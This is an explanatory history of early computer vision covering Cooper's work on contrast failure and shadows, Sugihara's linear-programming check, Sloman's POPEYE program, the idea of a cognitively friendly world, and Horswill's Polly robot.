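Cooper (2001) worked out what happens to labelling when a catalogue systematically allows for lost lines in *The Interpretation of Line Drawings with Contrast Failure and Shadows*. Contrast failure is his term for an edge in the scene that makes no visible change of brightness in the image. His main catalogue covers boundaries between parallel surfaces. For example, when the top of a box and the table beneath it have the same colour and lighting, they look identical and the line between them disappears.

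Waltz filtering depends on each line having the same label along its whole length, and a missing line can break that rule. When the stem of a T disappears, the crossbar looks like one uninterrupted line, but its label may change where the stem used to meet it, for example from boundary to concave.

This makes it easier to decide whether a drawing has any labelling. Since boundary and concave labels can change into one another without any visible sign, Cooper merged them into a single label, which leaves most lines either convex or not convex. An arrow's shaft must then have the opposite label to both of its barbs. Every rule reduces to conditions on one or two lines, and a known method can test all these conditions in time proportional to the size of the drawing.

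Shadows have the opposite effect. Cooper proved that labelling drawings with shadows is NP-complete, whether or not lines are missing. For the hardest cases of an NP-complete problem, the running time of every known method grows exponentially. His proof builds drawings that behave like logical formulas. A line labelled as a shadow stands for "false", and one labelled as an edge of an object stands for "true". Some arrangements of junctions copy a value, others reverse it, and others require at least one of three values to be true. A program that could quickly label every such drawing could also quickly solve any problem written in this logical form.

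The difficulty comes from deciding which lines are shadows. If those lines are already identified, the problem becomes easy again. But Kirousis and Papadimitriou had shown in 1988 that labelling perfect drawings of flat-faced objects is NP-complete even without shadows. This doesn't contradict Waltz's experience that his program's running time was roughly proportional to the number of lines. He was filtering drawings of ordinary scenes, while the proof concerns the hardest drawings anyone could construct.

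A labelling problem can be easy to solve and still have a useless answer. Cooper measured how much a catalogue narrows the choice of labellings by calculating how many bits of information it provides about each end of a line. Unless this number exceeds a threshold, the expected number of wrong labellings can't shrink towards zero as drawings get larger.

| Type of drawing | Information per line end (bits) | Threshold |
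|---|---|---|
| No missing lines, no shadows | 3.22 | 3.00 |
| No missing lines, with shadows | 4.28 | 3.59 |
| Missing lines, no shadows | 2.44 | 3.00 |
| Missing lines, with shadows | 3.57 | 3.59 |

Shadows make labelling harder to compute but provide more information, as Waltz had found with his larger set of labels. Missing lines remove so much information that the catalogue falls below the threshold, even with shadows. The figures are pessimistic for blocks because they were calculated on the assumption that any line may be curved.

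Cooper recovered some of the lost information from the positions of lines, which Waltz's program had mostly ignored. If a straight line stops short but points exactly at a junction, it probably continues unseen to that junction. In one of his examples, this reduced the possible labellings of an L junction from 43 to 11, and a further rule against shadows reduced them to 4. The same junction had 12 possible labellings when the whole line was visible, because part of a line can disappear only under particular conditions, which makes a partly missing line more informative.

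Other clues came from matching a corner with the shadow it casts. In one of Cooper's sample drawings, the catalogue gave almost no information about one object. Choosing the labelling that assumes the fewest missing lines would have labelled the object's shadow correctly but the object itself completely wrongly, because the object had a possible labelling with no missing lines. Once Cooper assumed that the position of the light was known, the program could match five corners with their shadows and work out that the object's two visible faces were flat.

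Cooper's main catalogue does not cover the damaged cube. The missing line separated two faces at right angles, which look equally bright only if the light happens to fall on both in the same way, and the catalogue excludes that coincidence. Cooper acknowledged that real cameras would lose lines in such cases too. He also considered drawings in which any edge of an object might be missing. Without shadows, the problem remains easy, but the constraints are even weaker.

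### A corner in slightly the wrong place

A drawing can have every line, junction type and label right and still be geometrically impossible. Kokichi Sugihara, who studied the problem in the 1980s, used the example of a pyramid with its top cut off. Seen from above, a pyramid like this with a triangular base appears as a small triangle inside a large one, with three lines joining their corners. These three lines are the edges between the sloping sides, so for the drawing to be possible, they must all meet when extended, at the point where the tip of the pyramid used to be.

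If the large triangle's corners are at (0, 100), (−90, −60) and (90, −60), and the small triangle's are at (0, 50), (−45, −30) and (45, −30), the three joining lines meet at (0, 0) when extended. If the small triangle's top corner is moved one unit to the right, its joining line passes about two units from the point where the other two meet. Three flat sides can't produce such a drawing, although most people wouldn't notice the difference. Waltz filtering doesn't detect the problem either, because all the junctions keep their types and all the labels still agree.

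The trouble appears when a program calculates the shape. Cooper credits Sugihara with using linear programming, a standard method for solving sets of linear equations and inequalities, to test whether a labelled drawing can depict a solid. Each corner has an unknown depth, and each face is a plane described by three unknown numbers. The equations require every corner to lie in the planes of its faces. The inequalities express the labels, for example by requiring a surface to be in front of the one it hides.

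The three sloping sides have six corners between them. Each corner has an unknown depth, and each side's plane takes three numbers to describe, so there are 6 + 3 × 3 = 15 unknowns. Each side has four corners, which gives 12 equations. In the exact drawing, one of these equations follows from the others, so four numbers remain free. Three of them position a plane in space, and the fourth determines how far the pyramid stands out. The one-unit error makes all 12 equations independent, which removes the fourth free number. All three sides must then lie in the same plane, and the pyramid has no depth.

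Sugihara addressed this by treating the measured positions as approximate. He used the list of which corners belong to which faces to choose equations that can still be solved when the corners move slightly. The program sets the other equations aside, solves for the planes, and then moves the affected corners to the points where their planes meet. For the pyramid, it could drop the requirement that the displaced corner lie in one of its two sloping sides, solve for the planes, and then move the corner to the point where both sides and the top meet.

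Someone still has to decide how far a corner may move, because too large a limit would turn a deliberately impossible drawing into a possible one. The remedy also requires information in advance about which faces meet at each corner. Cooper noted that Sugihara's method still assumed a drawing with no missing lines.

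## How did POPEYE read words in broken pictures, and when did it fail?

Sloman's group at Sussex built POPEYE for pictures that Waltz's program could not accept. POPEYE started from scattered dots rather than a complete line drawing, and part of its task was to work out which dots formed a line.

Sloman (1978) described POPEYE in *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*. Each picture was a grid of black and white cells. The black cells, or dots, traced the outlines of capital letters that overlapped like pieces of cut card. The group's software drew the letters and could then add positive noise (spurious dots) and negative noise (missing dots). In the main example, the letters spell EXIT. Most people can read the word, often before they have recognised every letter, although some have trouble with their first such picture. The dots become highly ambiguous when people look at parts of the picture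 through a small hole in a sheet of paper.

POPEYE was named after POP-2, the programming language the group wrote it in. David Owen, Geoffrey Hinton and Frank O'Gorman worked on the program with Sloman. The four of them and Frank Birch co-wrote a six-page conference paper on the project, Sloman, Owen and colleagues (1978), *Representation and Control in Vision*. Sloman's book also referred readers to Sloman and Hardy (1976), *Giving a Computer Gestalt Experiences*, for more detail. A Gestalt is a whole that affects how a person sees its parts.

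### Sorting dots into lines

Many sets of dots in a noisy picture lie in a straight line by accident, and people do not normally notice them. People can easily pick out the dots along a real line once they have seen it, but a program cannot do that for a line it has not yet found. Sloman pointed out that the problem is circular, because linking a fragment to the right neighbours helps the program interpret it, and interpreting it helps the program find those neighbours.

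POPEYE first sampled parts of the picture until it had found several fairly unambiguous fragments that suggested lines. It then compared the possible lines across the whole picture and chose those with the most support, which Sloman called bold lines. This method relied on long stretches of clear fragments being unlikely to occur by accident.

Sloman's chapter does not give the thresholds that POPEYE used, but a rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much checking longer rows of dots helps to separate real lines from noise. Suppose that noise blackens one cell in ten at random in a picture of 100 by 100 cells. Any three cells in a row then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of all being black. A row can start at about 10,000 places and run in four directions (across, down or along either diagonal), so noise alone produces about 40 such rows. If the program instead looks for rows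 of ten cells with at least eight black, noise will produce a false line in only one or two pictures out of a hundred. A real line in which each dot has a one-in-five chance of being missing will pass this test 68 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent if the program required all ten dots.

The program then searched more closely around each bold line for evidence that the line was the edge of a bar. A few dots that would have been inconclusive elsewhere counted as evidence there. If the program found a second bold line parallel to the first, it took the pair as evidence of a bar.

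Working in this order also reduced searching. In plain block capitals with no overlaps, EXIT has 36 straight edges: 12 each for the E and the X, 4 for the I and 8 for the T. If noise added 40 short false lines, a program would have 2,850 pairs of lines to compare, and very few would be the two sides of a bar. A program that starts with the boldest lines and looks only near them can ignore most of the pairs.

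### Six domains

Sloman divided the program's knowledge into domains. Each domain covers one kind of structure and has its own concepts and rules.

| Domain | What it contains | In a picture of EXIT |
|---|---|---|
| Dots | Black and white cells in a grid | Rows of dots along the outlines of the letters, with gaps and stray dots |
| Lines | Straight segments on a flat surface, and the junctions between them | 36 segments if nothing overlaps |
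| Bars | Flat plates made of rectangular bars, which can hide one another | Nine bars: four in the E, two in the X, one in the I and two in the T |
| Strokes | Abstract strokes with a length, a direction and connections to other strokes | The arrangement of strokes that makes up each letter |
| Letter sequences | Letters in order, whether or not they form a word | E, X, I, T |
| Words | The sequences that the program has stored as words | EXIT |

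An item in one domain can have several meanings in the next. A horizontal line can be part of the top or bottom edge of a bar, and an L junction can be the corner of a single bar or part of a join between two bars. Bars, unlike lines, can also be partly hidden. When one bar passes behind another, the program has to infer that the bar behind continues where it is out of sight.

A pattern of dots can depict a bar, but Sloman did not define a bar as a particular pattern of dots, and the program's rules about how bars join and overlap don't refer to dots. Strokes are even more abstract. A bar depicts a stroke in POPEYE's pictures, while a curved or tapering patch of ink can depict the same stroke in ordinary print.

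### From bars to a word

When several bars or parts of bars formed a familiar arrangement, POPEYE used it as a cue for a letter. Sloman gave the example of a vertical bar with a horizontal bar extending left from its middle. Among capital letters, this strongly suggests H, so a program can guess H and look for another vertical bar at the left end of the horizontal one. If the horizontal bar extended right instead, E and F would also fit, and the program would need more evidence to choose.

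POPEYE used the same cycle of cue, guess and test as Roberts's program, but at several levels. A bold line could suggest a bar, a group of bars a letter, and a few letters a word. Each guess then guided the search for more detail. According to a note Sloman added in 2001, the program found likely words with a technique similar to spelling correction, comparing an incomplete sequence of letters with its stored words and ranking the best candidates. It could then return to the picture to check a doubtful letter.

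Suppose POPEYE has found E, X and T, with an unclear letter before the T. The stored word EXIT suggests that the unclear letter is I. If so, there must be an I-shaped plate there, and any edge of it that no other letter covers should appear as a line. The program can calculate where these lines should be, group the dots that lie along them, and conclude that some dots are missing. In Sloman's picture, the top of the I is separate from the rest, and he noted that without knowledge of letters there would be no strong reason to connect the two.

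The safety of such a guess depends on the vocabulary. If the second letter were unclear instead, EDIT, EMIT and EXIT would all fit, and the program would have to look for the strokes that distinguish D, M and X.

In the 1978 edition, the arrows in the diagram of the domains pointed only upwards, from dots to words, although the text described processing in both directions. Sloman corrected the diagram in 2007, explaining that the original did not show how the program worked.

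Sloman also wanted the program to use the general style of a picture, such as letters that all have the same height or bars that all have the same width. If the program has worked out the height of the letters, it can tell that a line is too short and probably has a piece missing. Individual letters can break the pattern, so he recommended that the program keep checking for evidence against its assumptions about style.

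The program did not have to finish all this work. If it had found parts of an E or an X and part of an I, and the picture seemed to contain about four letters, it could conclude that the word was EXIT and stop looking for the remaining strokes. Sloman defended such shortcuts by arguing that an animal or a robot in a rapidly changing world may not have time to check everything.

### Several processes at once

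A simpler program would find all the lines, then all the bars, then all the letters. Several researchers at MIT had already rejected this arrangement in favour of what they called heterarchy, in which each part of a program can call on the others. Sloman's main example was Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis, which dealt with English sentences about objects on a table. When a sentence has two grammatical readings, the part of such a program that handles grammar can call the part that handles meaning to help choose between them.

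POPEYE also mixed bottom-up and top-down processing, and Sloman recalled in 2001 that other researchers tended to assume the group was repeating MIT's point. In the same note, he explained how POPEYE differed from heterarchic programs, which typically had only one process active at a time. That process stayed active until it called another, and no other part of the program could interrupt it with a result it had not requested. A process that failed to detect it was following a false lead could remain stuck forever.

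POPEYE ran processes in different domains concurrently. Some collected statistics about the whole picture, and others searched for dots that might be parts of lines. Other processes kept track of junctions, paired lines into bars or tried to interpret bars as strokes. Priorities determined which processes could use scarce resources. These priorities could change when new information arrived, even if no process had requested it.

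Suppose one process is fitting two bars together as part of an E, although they belong to different letters, and another process finds that one bar continues behind the other and comes out on the far side. In POPEYE, this finding could interrupt the attempt to build an E. In a heterarchic program, the process building the E would have to request the information, and it would do so only if its programmer had anticipated the problem.

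A programmer could narrow the gap between the two designs by making each process in a heterarchic program stop regularly and check for new results. How practical this is depends on how many checks the programmer would have to foresee. Sloman's comparison rests on his own description of both designs, and he did not report running a heterarchic program on POPEYE's pictures.

### Strokes instead of junctions

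The group changed its mind about which parts of a picture were most useful. It first treated line junctions as the basic elements and tried to write grammars that combined them into letters, much as a grammar combines words into sentences. By 1980 it treated bars as fundamental and gave junctions a smaller role in helping to divide the picture into parts. David Owen explained why in *Intermediate Descriptions in POPEYE*, published in the 1980 conference proceedings of AISB, the British-based society for research on artificial intelligence.

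Owen considered junctions "vulnerable". A junction exists only if two lines meet in exactly the right way, so a small change can destroy it while leaving the letter readable. The misplaced corner in the cube drawing caused the same problem.

He proposed to describe a letter by its strokes instead. Each stroke would have measurements, such as its direction, length and the positions of its ends. The description would specify how the strokes' measurements compare with one another, and a picture would match if the comparisons were close enough.

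For example, an ideal T might have a horizontal stroke from (0, 10) to (10, 10) and a vertical stroke from (5, 0) to (5, 10). If noise removes the top of the vertical stroke, so that it ends at (5, 8), a program that looks for a T junction finds nothing, because the strokes no longer touch. But a program that compares strokes can still detect that they are at right angles and that the vertical one points at the middle of the horizontal one. The gap between them is 2 units instead of 0, which counts as a small error if the tolerance is 3. As with Horn's line finder, someone has to choose the tolerances. If they are too loose, a V can match the description of an L.

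Owen applied the same reasoning to the blocks world. He argued that a program should look for a cube's surfaces before its forks and arrows, because a surface means something by itself, while a fork only shows how three surfaces happen to meet in the picture. He pointed out that the usual view of a cube shows three faces but seven junctions. He also observed that most people asked to draw a cube complete one surface at a time rather than one corner at a time. This observation is informal, and how people draw may differ from how they see.

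He had only partly applied his proposal to POPEYE. Owen reported in his AISB paper that the program still described letters by the junctions between their strokes, and that the group was developing an alternative. He discussed only letters made of straight strokes.

### What the group built in

POPEYE did not need clean pictures, but it made many other assumptions. The letters had to be flat, made of straight bars, and match descriptions that the group had stored. The program also had a stored list of words. The pictures had no curves, movement or shades of grey, and their only depth was the order in which the letters overlapped. The program learned none of its knowledge from examples, although Sloman discussed how a later version might, for instance by discovering which fragments never occur in any known letter and then treating their appearance as a sign that it had linked the wrong pieces.

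The noise in POPEYE's pictures came from software that drew each letter correctly and then added or removed dots. Photographs contain other kinds of disturbance, such as shadows that form long, continuous lines. POPEYE would have particular trouble with these lines, because it treated length as a sign that a line was real.

Sloman chose a simple world because he wanted the program to have fairly full knowledge of its structure, and he admitted that even this was "proving harder than we anticipated". He argued that programs for more complex worlds used a smaller share of the structure visible in their pictures. In 2001 he described POPEYE as an attempt at a proof of principle that processes in different domains could cooperate to find an interpretation without a long search.

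In the same notes he said he had assumed that all visual processes contributed to a single description of the scene. He later concluded that people and animals use visual information for several purposes at once, such as keeping their balance and planning their next action, and that each purpose may need different information.

### How it failed

In 2015 Sloman wrote that POPEYE could often identify a word before it had processed all the evidence, but was sometimes wrong when noise or overlapping letters had hidden some of that evidence. Further processing would have revealed the mistake. He compared this to greeting someone in the street and realising a moment later, when the person is out of sight, that it was a stranger. Mistakes like this, and the errors people make when proofreading, were among the reasons for POPEYE's design.

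The error came from stopping early, the same shortcut that made the program fast. A wrong answer from POPEYE was still a familiar word, so, as with SEE, nothing in the output showed the mistake. POPEYE could at least have detected some of its mistakes by continuing to work, but it would have lost the time the shortcut saved.

Sloman described a more general failure in 1978. Given a very messy and confusing picture, he wrote, the program would become confused and "start floundering", as people do. He did not describe a particular picture that made it flounder or what it did when that happened. He called many of its strategies "highly fallible" and said they depended on a "cognitively friendly" world, one regular enough that quick guesses are usually right.

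The earlier calculation suggests one way this could happen. If one cell in ten is blackened at random, the test for rows of ten cells will produce almost no false lines. With two in ten, it will produce about three per picture, and with four in ten, about 490, far more than the 36 real edges of EXIT. Parallel pairs of false lines would suggest false bars, which could suggest false letters. Sloman's list of unsolved problems included how to control a program that has cues for many different stored shapes.

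POPEYE's design made it less brittle than a Waltz filter when a small part of the picture was missing. A few lost dots weakened the support for a line, but other evidence could make up for the loss. The calculation shows, however, that a method can tolerate light noise very well and still go from working to failing over a fairly narrow range of heavier noise.

In the same chapter, Sloman warned against treating POPEYE as an explanation of human vision, partly because people cope much more flexibly with noise, distortion and missing pieces. He also noted that people read new pictures of this kind much faster after seeing one or two, and POPEYE had no comparable way to improve. So although both the program and people eventually become confused, people may be able to cope with much worse pictures.

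### How good is the evidence?

Neither Sloman's chapter nor Owen's AISB paper reports how many pictures the group tested the program on, how often it found the right word, or how the results changed as the noise increased. The group could in principle have run such a test, because it made the pictures with its own software and so knew the right answer for each one and could control the noise.

In his 1978 book, Sloman wrote that POPEYE could find letters and words in pictures like the main EXIT example, in which the letters overlap and the outlines are broken. He described extra noise as part of the task, but his clearest statement that POPEYE could cope with it came 37 years later, in a 2015 note accompanying a noisier picture of EXIT that was not in the original book. As the project's leader, he was in a good position to know, but the note does not include any measurements either.

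On 17 April 1978, BBC Open University (1978) broadcast a 24-minute programme from Sussex that demonstrated POPEYE for a course on cognitive psychology. According to the catalogue description, Sloman showed students a set of dots that spelled "exit" and asked what they saw. The programme then showed POPEYE running at high speed, and again slowly while he explained each step. Several people played the parts of its sub-programs and described their jobs. The broadcast is good evidence that POPEYE was a working program, but not of how reliable it was, because the presenters could choose the picture in advance.

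### The end of the project

Sloman wrote in 1978 that a full account of POPEYE could fill a small book and that he would publish the details later. In 2001 he reported that no fuller description had appeared. A grant application to extend the project had also failed in about 1978. He attributed both the lack of a fuller description and the failed application partly to the growing influence of David Marr, whose followers thought the group's mixture of top-down and bottom-up processing was misguided.

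The work did not stop at once. In 1980 Owen was still describing changes to the letter models and thanked Britain's Science Research Council for its support. When the money ran out, Hinton was replacing the spelling-correction method with a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. The group could train it on known words, and it would then suggest the most likely word for an incomplete sequence of letters. POPEYE's knowledge of words would therefore have come partly from examples, while the lower domains would still have used descriptions the group had written by hand.

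Some of the group's ideas about control also appeared in a program that did not involve pictures. In the same AISB volume as Owen's paper, Allan Ramsay described SH4, which matched English descriptions of procedures with the computer programs that were supposed to carry them out. SH4 used several unreliable routines to guess which part of a description belonged to which part of a program. A scheduler decided when to run them and started a slower checking process once they had produced enough possible links. Ramsay credited the scheduler's design to ideas from vision and speech-understanding systems and cited the POPEYE group's 1978 paper as one of his sources.

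## What is a cognitively friendly world, and is it reasonable to assume one?

POPEYE's quick guesses depended on what Sloman called a "cognitively friendly" world. He thought people had evolved in a relatively friendly environment, and he argued that it can be rational for a person or a machine to rely on the world being friendly.

### What the phrase covers

Sloman used the phrase at three points in his chapter on perception, with a different emphasis each time.

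When Sloman introduces the term "cognitively friendly", he means that real things cluster into kinds. Many animal shapes are geometrically possible, but few of them exist. A bat may be halfway between a mouse and a bird, but most shapes in between don't belong to any animal. Anyone who knows the existing kinds can compare what they see with only those. Sloman compares this to knowing common phrases, which lets a listener recognise a whole phrase without working out its grammar.

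In the description of POPEYE's strategies, a cognitively friendly world is one where the pictures are not too messy or confusing. In the explanation of how the program could stop early, it is one where the evidence is redundant, so that a person or program can miss part of it and still get the right answer from the rest.

Clustering is one source of redundancy, but some of these assumptions can hold where others fail. A well-lit serial number is not messy, but if any digit can follow any other, seeing some digits doesn't help anyone guess a hidden one. A straight edge is redundant whatever kind of object it belongs to, because someone who sees both ends can usually fill in the middle. A familiar word on a rain-streaked sign belongs to a known kind and has redundant letters, but the rain may hide too many of them for anyone to read the word.

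Friendliness also depends on what the program knows. Sloman noted that a program familiar only with capital letters would not recognise most of the accidental fragments in POPEYE's pictures, so it would not waste time on them. A program that knew a world where those fragments meant something might find the same picture more confusing.

### How much a word list saves

A made-up example shows how much these assumptions can reduce the information a program needs. Four capital letters can form 26⁴ = 456,976 strings, so identifying one takes about 18.8 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. If the program can assume that a sign carries one of 500 stored words, it needs only about 9 bits.

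If the program has read E, X and T, the list can narrow the unclear letter from 26 possibilities to the I of EXIT, and the program can fill it in without examining it. If the sign actually says EXAT, perhaps because that is a company's name, the program has the same three letters and the same list, so it answers EXIT again with the same confidence.

The longer the list, the more often a second word will fit. If the words were scattered at random among the possible strings, the chance that another word matched the same three letters would be about 3 per cent with 500 words and about 25 per cent with 5,000. Real words, such as EDIT, EMIT and EXIT, are more alike than random strings.

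Redundancy also helps less as pictures get messier. If each letter is legible nine times out of ten, at least three of the four will be legible on about 95 per cent of signs. If each is legible only half the time, this falls to 31 per cent.

How often the program makes a confident mistake depends on what the unlisted signs look like. Suppose one sign in ten is not on the list, and one randomly chosen letter of every sign is unclear. If the unlisted signs are random strings, their clear letters will match a stored word less than 3 per cent of the time. The program will then make a confident mistake on only about 0.3 per cent of all signs. For most of the other unlisted signs, no stored word will fit, which is a useful warning.

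If the unlisted signs are instead stored words with one letter changed, the changed letter will be the unclear one a quarter of the time. The program will make a confident mistake on about 2.5 per cent of all signs, nearly ten times as many as in a world full of random strings. This shortcut is therefore less reliable when the world closely resembles the friendly one.

### Can a fallible method be rational?

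Sloman defended fallible shortcuts by arguing that an animal that waits for proof of danger may run too late. He thought philosophers' traditional interest in what people can prove beyond doubt had little to do with real life or with designing intelligent machines. A designer mostly has to make trade-offs under uncertainty. For example, storing a very large number of common patterns can be rational even if a program could work them out from general rules, because the extra memory saves time.

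People sometimes misrecognize things, which shows that a capable visual system can make mistakes, but not that any particular shortcut is good. Evolution and experience have had a long time to fit human shortcuts to the places where people live, whereas POPEYE's shortcuts fitted its pictures because the same group had designed both.

Suppose a shortcut saves time s but gives a wrong answer with probability e, and each wrong answer wastes time C. If the slower method is always right, the shortcut is better on average when e × C < s. A shortcut that saves two seconds and is wrong once in a hundred times is worth using if an error wastes less than 200 seconds. If the world becomes less friendly and the shortcut is wrong one time in five, the limit falls to 10 seconds.

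Sloman's example of the animal is persuasive partly because an animal that flees from a harmless shadow loses only a little energy. Deciding just as hastily that a shape in the grass is harmless would save the same amount of time but could be fatal. The need for speed alone therefore does not justify a shortcut. POPEYE's pictures did not change while it worked, so waiting posed no danger.

The harm an error does also depends on whether anyone notices it. Someone who misreads a sign and finds a locked door loses a few seconds. A program that passes a wrong word to another program can cause many more errors before anyone discovers the first.

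Researchers disagreed about how friendly ordinary scenes are. By Sloman's later account, David Marr argued that natural images contain far more information than artificial pictures like POPEYE's, so a program that used it would not need such elaborate top-down guidance. Sloman replied that natural images are often badly degraded too, by poor light, mist, dirty windows, foliage or rapid movement. A designer therefore has to find out whether a program will receive information-rich or degraded images.

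### Monitors

Sloman proposed that an intelligent system should detect failed assumptions using processes he called monitors. A monitor runs alongside other processes and alerts them when it finds a particular kind of event. He described monitors in a chapter that sketches a design for a complete intelligent mechanism rather than a working program.

General-purpose monitors run often and apply simple tests that are useful in many situations. One might check a small region of a camera image for any change in brightness. Special-purpose monitors run only when there is a reason to look for something in particular, and their tests can be more complicated. For example, someone simplifying an equation has to avoid dividing by zero, but an expression that equals zero may be hard to recognise. Sloman gave the example a² + (a + b)(b − a) − b², which is always zero because the product in the middle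 equals b² − a².

For pictures like POPEYE's, he wanted monitors to look for evidence against the program's assumptions about style. A similar monitor could help with the EXAT sign. After guessing EXIT, the program could calculate where the edges of the I should be and compare them with the dots in the picture. If parts of the A were visible, its sloping strokes would leave many dots that did not fit the guess, although noise would leave some too.

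Sloman acknowledged that general-purpose monitors would always be "crying wolf", and that the system would sometimes ignore them. Suppose a program's guesses are wrong 1 per cent of the time, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of the wrong guesses and 5 per cent of the right ones. In 1,000 guesses, the monitor will flag 9 of the 10 wrong ones and about 50 of the 990 right ones, so about 85 per cent of its alarms will be false. In a friendlier world, with fewer wrong guesses, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

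Monitors can also miss failures. Sloman suggested one that would detect when the system had returned to an earlier state, so that the system could stop repeating itself. But two states can be alike in so many ways that no single procedure can test for all of them. The designer would have to choose a few, such as a return to the same place. Sloman regarded gaps like this as unavoidable in a complex system. Monitoring also takes time, and a program that checked every guess thoroughly would lose the speed it gained by guessing.

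### Matching a shortcut to its environment

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist and AI pioneer, argued in the 1950s that how well a simple rule works depends on the environment. He later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the environment as one blade and the mental ability of the person or animal as the other.

In a 1956 paper, Simon imagined a creature that needs only food and wanders at random until it sees some. If there is enough food and the creature can see far enough, it can survive without calculating the best route. Suppose that each move brings 1,000 new places into view and that one place in 10,000 has food. The creature's chance of seeing no food in 100 moves is about 1 in 22,000. If food is twenty times scarcer, the chance rises to about 61 per cent. The creature follows the same rule in both cases, but in the second it will probably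 starve if it can't last longer than 100 moves without food.

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have studied this fit between rules and environments, which they call ecological rationality, since the 1990s. One of their rules, called take-the-best, decides which of two things is greater, such as which of two cities has more people. It checks clues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first clue that favours one city. In a 1999 comparison on 20 sets of real data, take-the-best was right in 71 per cent of new cases, compared with 68 per cent for multiple regression, a standard statistical method that combines all the clues.

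Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage worked out when it is safe to ignore the remaining clues. Suppose a slower method gives each yes-or-no clue a weight and adds up the weights for each city. If the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, each clue outweighs all the later ones together, so take-the-best always agrees with the slower method. If the weights are 8, 6 and 5, the last two clues together can outweigh the first, so the methods can disagree.

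This is more precise than calling a world friendly, because it specifies the property the shortcut needs and the slower method the shortcut matches when the world has that property. Ian Horswill, a researcher at MIT, made a similar comparison for a robot's vision.

### Polly the tour guide

*Polly* (Horswill, 1993) describes a robot that gave simple tours of the seventh floor of MIT's AI laboratory. The robot roamed the corridors and offered a tour to anyone who approached. Visitors accepted by waving a foot, because it could see only their legs and feet. It processed an image of 64 by 48 pixels fifteen times a second, and its program was less than a thousand lines long, not counting some supporting code.

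Polly avoided obstacles by using one camera to find the clear parts of the floor. The program searched each column of the image from the bottom up until it found a sharp change in brightness. The further up it got, the more clear floor there was in that direction, and the robot steered towards the clearer side. This is simpler than a common method that uses two cameras, which requires matching features between their images and calculating how far away each feature is.

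Horswill worked out the conditions under which this method is correct in *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment*. A robot's habitat, in his terms, is the set of environments in which it works, and habitat constraints are the conditions that define that set. The two main constraints for Polly's method are the ground-plane constraint, which requires all obstacles to rest on a flat floor, and the background-texture constraint, which requires the floor to look uniform and the obstacles to stand out from it.

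The ground-plane constraint lets the program use height in the image instead of distance. If a camera points straight ahead from a height h, a spot on the floor at distance d appears f × h/d below the centre of the image, where f is the focal length of the lens. Doubling the distance halves this value, so more distant spots appear higher in the image. Polly's camera pointed slightly downwards, which changes the formula, but more distant spots still appear higher. The robot needed only this ordering because it only had to compare one side with the other.

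The constraint excludes a pyramid standing on its point. Such a pyramid touches the floor farther from the robot than its nearest part is, so the robot would overestimate how far it could drive before hitting it.

Horswill derived Polly's method from the two-camera method by making one replacement at a time. Each replacement left the robot's behaviour unchanged wherever a particular constraint held. If g is the general method, s is the simple one, and C₁ to Cₙ are the constraints, their habitats satisfy

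H(s) ⊇ H(g) ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ.

The simple method works wherever the general method works and all the constraints hold, and it may also work elsewhere. The two-camera method makes assumptions too. The laboratory's carpet looked blank from a distance, so it had no features to match, and the program would have had to assume that the blank area was flat. On a floor with no texture, that assumption could make the program miss a sudden drop.

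The derivation also shows which part of the program depends on each constraint:

| Constraint | What it made simpler | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles rest on a flat floor | Using height in the image as a measure of distance | An overhanging object seems further away than it is |
| The floor looks uniform and obstacles stand out | Finding obstacles from changes in brightness | Polly braked for reflections, strong shadows and boundaries between carpets |
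| The robot sees each landmark from about the same position | Comparing the current view with a stored description | Polly missed landmarks while steering back from an obstacle, or in wide, cluttered corridors |
| The corridors form a grid | Choosing a direction by comparing the robot's coordinates with the goal's | The robot may need to plan a route |

Polly's corridor-following program ran for hundreds of hours. It worked on every floor of the building where Horswill tested it except the ninth, where the robot braked for reflections of the ceiling lights in the shiny floor. An unnecessary stop only wastes time, but mistaking an obstacle for clear floor is more serious. When Horswill tested Polly at Brown University, the boundary between the floor and the wall was sometimes too faint for the robot to detect.

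Recognising places was the weakest part of the system. If a chair was in view when Horswill stored a picture of a place, Polly could not recognise that place after someone moved the chair. In ten trials, Polly recognised the kitchen every time when travelling east and eight times when travelling west. But it could not recognise the kitchen when travelling west if someone had moved the water bottles in the doorway.

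The worst navigation failure occurred when the program located the robot east of its goal although it was at the western end of the building. One part of the program kept correcting the course, while another part, designed to free the robot when it got stuck, kept making the opposite correction. Horswill suggested that the program should detect when the robot was lost and stop correcting its course until it recognised a place, but he had not yet added this. Sloman's monitor for going round in circles was meant to catch the same kind of failure.

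Horswill also suggested giving a robot both a general method and a simple one, and switching between them. The robot would still have to detect when the constraints that the simple method relies on no longer held.

A list of habitat constraints may be incomplete, and some of the constraints may be false. Horswill mostly analysed his methods after building them, because he rarely understood his sensors and the environment well enough for his first attempt to work reliably. He regarded the constraints as partial theories of the environment that researchers had to test. There is some evidence that Polly's constraints were not specific to one robot. Horswill reported in *Specialization of Perceptual Processes* (1994) that his laboratory had reused the basic navigation methods on three other robots, and that other laboratories were starting to use them.

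### Habitat constraints for a word list

Horswill's analysis also works for the word-list shortcut. Choosing the only stored word that fits three clear letters gives the same answer as reading all four letters correctly, provided that:

- the sign carries a stored word;
- the program has read the three clear letters correctly;
- no other stored word fits those letters.

A world is friendly to this shortcut if these conditions usually hold there. The program can search its list for other matching words and recheck the clear letters in the picture. But it can't be sure that the sign carries a stored word without reading the unclear letter, which is the work the shortcut was supposed to save.

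## Did the larger knowledge-based systems of the 1980s cope with photographs?

The larger systems of the late 1970s and 1980s had to interpret photographs of real streets and airports, whereas POPEYE read pictures its builders had generated. They gave useful results on the few kinds of scene their builders had prepared them for, but extending them to other scenes was slow and uncertain.

### From lines to regions

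In a photograph of a house, brightness changes at the edges of the walls, but also at every tile, leaf and shadow. *The Schema System* (Draper, Collins and colleagues, 1989) reports that programs of moderate sensitivity could easily find over 4,000 lines and 300 regions in one outdoor scene. Segmentation divides an image into these regions, which are patches of similar brightness, colour or texture. Regions often don't match objects. A roof with one side in the sun may form two regions, while a shaded wall and the hedge in front of it may form one.

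Barrow and Tenenbaum (1975) argued in *Representation and Use of Knowledge in Vision* that earlier programs were limited because the computers of the time had forced programmers to compromise on sound principles for representing and using knowledge. If that was the main problem, more knowledge and faster computers should have brought large improvements.

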